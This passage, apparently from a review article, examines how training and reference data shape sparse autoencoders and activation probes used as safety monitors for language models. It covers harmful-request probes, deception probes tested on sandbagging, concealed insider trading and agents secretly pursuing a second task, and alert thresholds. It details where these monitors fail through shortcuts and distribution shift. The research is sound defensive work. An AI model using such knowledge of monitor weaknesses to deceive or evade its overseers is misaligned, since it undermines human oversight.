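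They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They call one of the top latents the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the retrained models made their answers less malicious. The rise in this latent's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined.

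Pretraining text supplied this latent, although the Pile SAE had none that matched refusal, probably in part because books and websites often contain villains and their speeches but rarely the moment just before an assistant answers a harmful request. Another likely reason is that the OpenAI dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen ones. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew the behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models that differed by only a short period of training.

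### Control tokens and the edges of conversations

Average scores can hide where an SAE fails. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored the control tokens separately in seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared three ways of preparing 41 million tokens of training text. Two joined texts together and cut the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens, one using Pile documents and the other using conversations and instructions. Their own method, FAST, ran each conversation through the model separately, so no token could attend to an unrelated conversation before it.

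They report the logarithm of the squared error to base 2, so a fall of 1 means half the error. These are two of their configurations:

| Error measured on | Pile in blocks | Conversations in blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.20 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| All tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.69 | −0.92 | −0.95 |

On Qwen's control tokens, changing the corpus from the Pile to conversations cut the error by a factor of about 13. Keeping the conversations separate then cut it by a further factor of 1.8. The headline comparison between FAST and the Pile, a factor of about 23, is therefore mostly an effect of the corpus. Over all the tokens in the Llama model, the corpus made a difference of only about 17% and separating the conversations about 2%. (The rows come from different models, so they illustrate the pattern without measuring it exactly.)

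One would expect a large effect at control tokens, since plain Pile text doesn't contain them. The gap also matters for safety tools, which often read the control tokens just before the answer. But Li and colleagues evaluated all three SAEs on conversations from the collection that supplied training text for two of them, which put the Pile SAE at a disadvantage. The comparison between FAST and conversations in blocks is fairer. FAST kept its advantage when they limited its context to 2,048 tokens, so longer contexts don't explain it.

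The corpus affected how understandable the latents were as well as the error. GPT-4o read the five passages that activated each latent most and rated the clarity of their shared pattern from 1 to 5. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 7.0% of latents scored 4 or 5 with the Pile, 10.2% with conversations in blocks and 21.1% with FAST. Separating the conversations raised this share more than switching from the Pile to conversations did.

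### A dictionary for one domain

An SAE has a fixed number of latents to cover its whole corpus, so a narrower corpus should leave more of them for each subject. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models with 195,000 medical exam and research questions (about 50 million tokens) and comparing them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so the medical SAEs did better on this subject with about 1% as much text because that text was medical.

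Some of the improvement may come from the format of the text rather than its medical content. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format to limit the number of latents the SAE needed for the structure of the text. Most of the examples were multiple-choice questions, and an SAE trained on thousands of them can reconstruct that format with few latents. Real clinical notes lack both the format and the tidy language, so a test on them would show how much of the improvement comes from the medical content.

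O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer domain-specific SAEs to ever larger general ones. This is reasonable advice for studying a known subject, but it is harder to follow when designing a monitor for a general-purpose chatbot, because the designer doesn't know in advance which subjects will come up. The dictionary would be least complete for the conversations nobody anticipated.

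### How much text is enough?

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many different activations an SAE needs if it can see each one repeatedly. They fixed the total number of training examples and varied how many of them were distinct, using web text and a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Explained variance rose quickly at first and then levelled off. With a total of 1.28 billion examples, these numbers of distinct activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result:

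| Latents | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 160 million |

By this standard, the 400 million tokens in the Qwen experiment were ample for 32,768 latents, so more Pile text would probably not have closed the gap with chat. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and types of SAE.

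The plateau is also a poor guide to rare concepts. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if activations were independent, a concept with frequency p would be completely absent from U of them with probability

(1 − p)^U

and that repeating the same activations can't bring it back. Take a concept that occurs once in 100 million positions. It has a 67% chance of being absent from 40 million activations, but almost no chance of being absent from 1.28 billion. Explained variance would hardly register the loss, because something so rare contributes almost nothing to the total. (The 13 or so occurrences in the larger sample might not earn the concept a latent anyway.) Real activations from one document resemble each other, which makes gaps more likely than the formula suggests.

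When the experiment was repeated with mathematical text and Python code, explained variance levelled off at 80 million and 40 million activations, respectively. Each SAE was evaluated on more text of the kind it was trained on. The results therefore show how much text it takes to cover one source well, but not whether web text can stand in for conversations.

### Looking up the right entry

Even if a dictionary contains a suitable latent, someone has to find it, usually by checking which latents best separate two sets of labelled examples. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, examined this step for answerability, meaning whether a model can answer a question from what it has read or knows. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, each with 131,000 latents, using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions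 about them.

The best latents identified unanswerable questions in SQuAD with about 80% accuracy, but their performance on other datasets was erratic. Several did well on equations with an undefined variable, and a few did well on another set of reading questions and on questions that required background knowledge about celebrities. They did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. Ordinary linear probes reached about 90% on SQuAD, and their accuracy also varied widely elsewhere.

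Heindrich and colleagues found that good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions did exist at an earlier layer, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. So a latent can fail on new text either because the dictionary lacks the right entry or because the search examples led to the wrong one. The two failures look the same, but searching again with examples of the new kind would distinguish them.

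The set of active latents can also change when the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 short prompts and altered each in six ways. They read the latents at the same word each time, using 27 published SAEs for eight models. One prompt was about a woman named Maya who bought tickets for a jazz concert. The overlap below is the number of latents active both before and after the change, divided by the number active in at least one case:

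| Change | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence in front about an office window | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | A note in front, with an instruction to ignore it | 0.36 |
| Instruction about the answer | A request to restate and answer | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | The label "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 |

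Adding a label to a sentence changed the active latents far more than changing the person the sentence was about. About half of the latents active with the format wrapper had been inactive on the plain prompt. The measure counts a latent as changed even if it was barely active, so it may exaggerate the difference. Still, when Mei and Ma trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the latents of two models, the six kinds of change altered 4.2–9.5% of the classifiers' decisions.

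A chat template is a longer and more distinctive wrapper than any of these, so a latent interpreted from plain sentences may not be active for the same content inside a conversation.

### How latents get their names

An SAE's latents have numbers but no names. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe the usual way of labelling them:

1. Run the model on a large dataset and record how active the latent is at every position.
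2. Collect the passages where it is most active.
3. Give these passages to a language model, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

The dataset in step 1 can differ from the one used to train the SAE, and it also affects the label. A search for the most activating passages always returns results, even if the dataset contains no example of what the latent responds to most. In that case, the label describes the closest match in the dataset.

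*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) shows the top passages for one latent in two datasets of 176,000 tokens each. In a benchmark of biology questions, the latent's activation peaked at 10.88, on text about natural selection, mutations and fitness. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, it peaked at 2.6, on text about adaptation, survival and advantages. The passages are related, and Farrell and colleagues reasonably treat the latent as having one meaning. But someone who saw only the web pages might have called it "having an advantage" and taken 2.6 for a strong activation, although it was less than a quarter of the peak on the biology questions.

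Wang and colleagues guarded against this by reading top-activating passages from both web text and chat. For three latents related to sarcasm, the web passages contained sarcastic advice, reported speech and fictional dialogue, while the chat passages were instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. The toxic persona latent activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents and on jailbreaks that have the model play a character. Either corpus alone would have given a narrower name, but each pair of descriptions is compatible with one underlying concept, which makes the names more convincing.

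Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to make labels depend less on the dataset. They worked with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation. One of their methods needs no dataset. It infers a latent's meaning from the model's weights and keeps only the tokens that activate the latent when the model processes them. It produced a description for 59% of latents in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest mostly depend on context, which a list of tokens can't capture.

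For those, their second method traces which earlier tokens caused the activation. It also draws passages from the whole range of activation strengths instead of only the top. Descriptions based on 2.3 billion tokens were still better than those based on 24 million, but some of the descriptions from the small dataset beat those that the usual procedure produced from the large one. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that doing without a dataset entirely remains difficult.

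### One neuron, several convincing patterns

Evidence that a label can depend on the dataset predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset could share an obvious pattern, while its top sentences in another dataset shared a different but equally convincing one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

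Suppose a neuron's activation is the amount of medical language in a passage plus the amount of legal language. Someone who labeled it from a collection of hospital records would see only medical passages at the top and label it "medical language". Someone who used court judgments would label it "legal language". Each label would fit every passage its author had read. More records from the same hospital would only make the first person more confident, but a single court judgment would reveal the mistake.

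This problem should affect SAE latents less than neurons, because the sparsity penalty encourages each latent to represent one thing. But a latent can still cover two concepts with little increase in training loss if the two rarely occur together in the training corpus, and the corpus used for labelling may contain only one of them.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem with simplified copies of small transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. They made the copies by reducing the number of dimensions in the models' internal representations or by grouping similar vectors together. The copies matched the originals closely on familiar data but less well on data that differed from it systematically. Sometimes the original handled the new data correctly and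 the copy failed, so a researcher who trusted the copy would have underestimated the model.

They didn't test SAEs, but an SAE's reconstruction is also a simplified copy of an activation, fitted to its training text. Measuring the reconstruction error on a sample of real conversations needs no labels and would reveal a general mismatch with that text. The average error could still be low if the SAE reconstructs rare events, such as harmful requests, poorly. The sample should therefore include enough of them to score separately, both at the control tokens and in the text.

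## Training sets of probes

A probe's reference distribution is its training set, which is labelled, unlike a sparse autoencoder's. For example, the set might contain prompts labelled harmful and prompts labelled harmless. During training, the probe can use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to harm.

### How a linear probe learns

A linear probe multiplies an activation x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

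p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The usual training method is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

over N examples. The label yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum. If it gives the correct label only 0.1, the example adds 2.3. The last term penalises large weights. Nothing in the loss depends on why the probe gets an example right.

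Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The second is 3 for a command and 0 for a question. In the training data, every harmful prompt happens to be a command and every harmless one a question. Either coordinate would separate the two classes, but the second differs more between them, so a smaller weight on it achieves the same separation and the penalty favours it. The best w is proportional to (1, 3), and the verdict depends on whether x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 is above zero:

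| Prompt | Activation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (1, 3) | 5 | Harmful (correct) |
| Harmless question | (0, 0) | −5 | Harmless (correct) |
| Harmless command | (0, 3) | 4 | Harmful (wrong) |
| Harmful question | (1, 0) | −4 | Harmless (wrong) |

A held-out fifth of the data contains only the first two kinds of prompt, so the probe scores 100% on it but is wrong every time on the other two kinds. More data from the same collections would not change this, but if all four kinds were equally common in training, the weight on the second coordinate would fall to zero. Prompt length, punctuation or the source of a dataset could cause the same error as the command form.

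In a March 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from HarmBench. Only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks.

### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines, which are similar to logistic regression, and read the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Trained on one harmless and one harmful dataset, the probes classified held-out prompts from the same two datasets with accuracy above 98%.

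They then tested the probes on datasets that were not in the training data. They report an accuracy loss of 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed figures differ greatly between harmless and harmful prompts. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, it fell by 56 to 99 points, and one probe detected none of the HarmBench requests. So the probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, rather than guessing at random.

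To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These scored 84–100% on held-out prompts from their own training datasets, mostly above 95%, so telling the malicious prompts from the benign ones in these datasets takes no understanding of harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. Probes in three models classified only 8–37% of these cleaned prompts correctly, flagging the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o also paraphrased cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

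Individual words also caused false positives. The false positive rate was 40–80% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The results on the cleaned prompts are strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing, but weaker evidence about what the models' activations contain, because the training data had no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones and so training did not penalise the probes for using phrasing. The paraphrasing test is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o's rewording may have made the prompts more like ordinary instructions in several ways at once.

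Using many datasets makes it harder for a single quirk to give away the label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts. They included harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary prompts. In standard cross-validation, a program holds out a random fifth of the prompts at a time, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole dataset at a time:

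| Model | AUROC, random prompts held out | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

(As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Some of the gap may come from how these figures combine datasets. Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and 11 of the 17 test datasets (Fomin had merged two of the 18) contain only one label. The AUROC therefore compares scores from different probes, which may not be on the same scale. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both labels, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

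Averages hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one held-out dataset, InjecAgent, but only 43% of the requests in HarmBench. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, using Llama's activations. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, which lowered overall accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the 16 directions apparently also carried information about harm. Removing them raised detection by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including this one, and none improved the overall result by more than 0.7 points.

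Fomin also trained a probe on SAE latents and checked how the latents' weights changed when each dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in Llama, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out. These look like shortcuts, but removing all 14 lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points because other latents compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

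### Probes that hold up

Smith and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They trained a linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, which is still present in a prompt when a jailbreak succeeds. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on a test set with different sources and jailbreaks.

They had prepared their training data more carefully than is usual. Besides the missing questions, they found other format differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and normalised the format to remove them. They put harmful requests inside four jailbreaks for training and kept two others for the test. They also turned harmful requests into harmless prompts, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the request. They tested on new versions of this trick, such as asking for synonyms of the key words, and on AdvBench,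 prompts that merely sound toxic, and internal chat data.

Smith and colleagues found that a probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they also worked on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe. The researchers had expected SAE probes to transfer better than ordinary ones, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up shortcuts.

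The SAEs did not capture some of the useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on SAE reconstructions of the activations, AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the drop.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. They discovered the question-mark shortcut by looking at which latents separated the two datasets, and the ordinary probe then benefited from the cleaned data. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such shortcuts with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also compared probes under scarce data, unequal classes, wrong labels and shifts in the data, and found that adding SAE probes to ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement.

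Other results are less favourable to ordinary probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that SAE-based probes did better than ordinary probes on raw activations. In Fomin's experiment, the ordinary probe did better in Llama (AUROC 0.912 against 0.838), but the SAE probe was more accurate in Gemma-3-27B (76% against 68%).

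*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on artificial prompts would work on real text. The researchers wanted the probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training prompts. Its first prompts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write prompts about them in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

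McKenzie and colleagues evaluated probes on Llama-3.3-70B with six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical records and real conversations with chatbots. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and they dropped the cases it was unsure about, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

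Some shortcuts remained after the filtering. A prompt about using the emergency exit to collect a food delivery counted as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

Wiryadi (2026) translated the test data into Indonesian and applied similar probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.905 to 0.896. This is encouraging, but AUROC within one language doesn't change if all the scores in that language shift up or down by the same amount. Such a shift could still cause many false alarms, like those of the monitor by Feng and colleagues that flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili.

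Chat formatting can weaken a probe without giving it a shortcut. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the training data from McKenzie and colleagues and reports that the chat template's tokens made up 53% of a training example. The paper leaves these tokens out because they are identical in both classes, so averaging over them diluted the signal. Leaving them out isn't always the right choice, since Smith and colleagues found that reading only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as taking the maximum over the whole prompt. That token is the same every time, but its activation depends on the text before it.

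### What could reconcile the results

These studies used different data as well as different models, layers and classifiers:

| Study | Where the two labels came from | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A separate dataset for each label | Caught 0–43% of harmful requests |
| Fomin | Many datasets, most with only one label | AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Smith and colleagues | Two datasets, with formats matched and disguised prompts added | AUROC of 0.999 |
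| McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o, which wrote both kinds | Mean AUROC above 0.91 |

The most plausible explanation is the difference in how closely the label matched the source. They matched perfectly in Wang and colleagues' data, so any quirk of a source dataset predicted the label. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both classes, so its general style did not help distinguish them. Smith and colleagues began with the same problem as Wang and colleagues but removed several of the quirks. They also included harmless prompts containing harmful text, which roughly filled in the missing rows from the small example above.

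The choice of test set may also matter. Smith and colleagues trained on HarmBench and tested partly on AdvBench. In Fomin's experiment with Llama, a probe trained without AdvBench caught 91% of its requests, which made it one of the easier held-out datasets, while HarmBench was the hardest. Wang and colleagues held out both.

The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off. If new harmful prompts all score −2, new harmless ones all score −6, and the cut-off is 0, the AUROC is a perfect 1 but the probe flags none of the harmful prompts. Some of the probes that failed so badly might have ranked new prompts quite well, in which case a lower cut-off would have made them more accurate. The published accuracies are not enough to tell whether any did.

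None of the four studies varied these factors one at a time. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from the training data by retraining the probes of Wang and colleagues on Google DeepMind's cleaned and augmented data, then reporting both accuracy and AUROC on the same test sets.

### Deception probes

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request because it depends on what the model is trying to do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by putting the same factual statement after two different system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person (described in Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The probe learns to tell which prompt the model received. It doesn't read the last five tokens of the statement, so that it can't simply judge whether the completed statement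 is true.

Using the same answers in both classes, but with different instructions, prevents a probe from relying on an answer's topic, length or wording. The probe could still rely on the difference in instructions. Probes trained this way had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, but later work found that they often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

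Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used a control set of ordinary chat. This is necessary because a probe can separate honest from deceptive answers within a scenario and still give high scores to conversations unrelated to deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives an example from models working as agents. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns. At a 1% rate, it detected only 18.9%.

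To find which part of the training data matters most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

With the original instructions, the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on that dataset to 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows that the activations usually contained the information needed to distinguish lies from honest answers.

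Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should choose probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they used the test results to pick them. The best single pair they chose in advance reached 0.721.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested eight earlier probes, including three from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true from false answers fairly well, but so could anyone who saw only the system prompts. They then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's system prompt. The AUROC of the probe trained on honest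 and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

Another test separated truth from instruction-following. The model was told to put its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4, so they tended to score the wrong answer as truer. The remaining probe failed other tests.

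Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts in several formats. In one format, the system prompt orders the model to give wrong answers, and the training data includes both the true answer and the false one, so obedience no longer predicts truth. This probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 on the character test is better evidence. Other shortcuts probably remain. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for specific shortcuts but only 0.171 on the character test.

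These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the default assistant would say as a lie, because it misleads users regardless of why the model gave it. Someone trying to detect intent to deceive might not want a probe to flag a model for playing a flat-earther when told to.

The largest training set for this purpose is FIBS, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Telling FIBS*. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Many transcripts end with a question such as whether the previous answer was accurate. These include all four combinations of honest and dishonest first answers and replies, so a lie in the first answer doesn't reveal whether the reply is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages.

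Probes for three large models were trained on between 3,000 and 153,000 of these examples and tested on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. Performance kept improving with more data, without leveling off. Every smaller training set drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment measures the benefit of more examples per family, but not how much of the probes' success comes from having 28 families.

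### Generalisation as a choice of subspace

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars proposed in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (September 2026) that this happens because of the directions the probe uses. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios, then tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

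They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, known as principal components. They then trained probes that could use only some of these components. The probes' weights always came from the role-play data:

| What the probe could use | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
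| About 15 components chosen with labelled test-type data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, a search added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved results on labelled examples from the new dataset. This shows that a good subspace exists, but the search can't find one before the new data arrives. For the middle row, a language model read the training texts at the two extremes of each component and rated whether the contrast between them would hold elsewhere. Its choices closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

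In the small example of commands and questions, a probe that could use only the first coordinate would have transferred perfectly, but it is hard to know which coordinate to keep. Yoo and Skapars found that keeping only the components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than using the full activation. Choosing the components with the most variance didn't help on the two harder datasets either. The study covers one model and one training set, and on its third test dataset the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

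### Prompting the model and using fewer positive examples

A developer can also change the activations that a probe reads. Tillman and Mossing gave a model a description of the monitoring task before reading its activations, a method they call prompted probing. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin tested which part of such a prompt is responsible for its effect. They added a short instruction after the user's message, read the probe at the end of the instruction, and then discarded the instruction so it couldn't affect the model's answer.

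They held out whole datasets, as in Fomin's earlier experiment. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, over nine datasets that contain attacks:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
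| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones, so the benefit came mostly from asking for a classification. Naming the real classes did help the probe catch more attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The gains were largest on datasets where the original probe was weakest. In Llama, for example, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself. Even the best average gain is small compared with the gaps of 8 to 16.5 points in Fomin's earlier study, though the two studies used different datasets.

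In the 2025 workshop paper *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim study probes for behaviour so rare that a developer has only a few examples of it. They trained the probes on every harmless example they had (1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonesty) rather than matching the number of positive examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples, this raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150, it made almost no difference.

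The extra harmless examples helped much less on a different kind of text. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positive examples, and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. What a probe learns from thousands of harmless emails may not apply to harmless text messages.

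The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, possibly because they began to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

Adding labelled examples from the intended setting to a probe's training set can improve the probe. An online summary of the research by McKenzie and colleagues, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reports that adding 32 such examples raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so even the smaller set needed 16 high-stakes cases, and a developer monitoring for something rare may not have that many real cases to label.

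## Thresholds and ordinary traffic in deployed monitors

To turn a probe into a monitor, a developer must also set an alert threshold, usually by choosing what fraction of a sample of harmless traffic the monitor may flag. This sample is a second reference distribution, separate from the probe's training set. If later traffic differs from the sample, even a probe that ranks requests well can raise far too many alerts or miss most of what it should catch.

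### How a shift in traffic changes the number of alerts

Suppose scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve and a developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of it. The threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If harmless scores later rise by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 9.2% of harmless requests exceed it. Alerts per million harmless requests rise from 10,000 to about 92,000.

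The same rise does proportionally more damage to a stricter threshold:

| False positive rate when set | After a rise of one standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 0.05% | 1.1% | 22 times |

The false positive rate can rise even if the average score of harmless traffic stays the same. If the standard deviation of those scores grows by half, a 1% rate becomes 6%. A new language, a new product or longer prompts could shift the average or widen the spread without anyone's intentions becoming more harmful.

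### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them. Out of a million requests, it catches 90 harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. After the shift above, only about 0.1% of alerts are correct. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alerts to be correct.

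This problem does not show up on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. There, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct, because it would flag 90 harmful requests for every harmless one.

Estimating a very low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless traffic. One cautious method is to use the highest score in a sample of m harmless requests as the threshold. If the requests are independent, the probability that the true false positive rate is still above α is

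(1 − α)^m

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum m of 59 requests for a limit of 5% at 95% confidence. The same formula requires 299 requests for a limit of 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. These sample sizes don't indicate how many harmful requests the monitor will catch. The calculation also assumes that the sample and the later traffic come from the same distribution, and the paper notes that no amount of extra data from the original source can guarantee this.

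### The Gemini probes and their datasets

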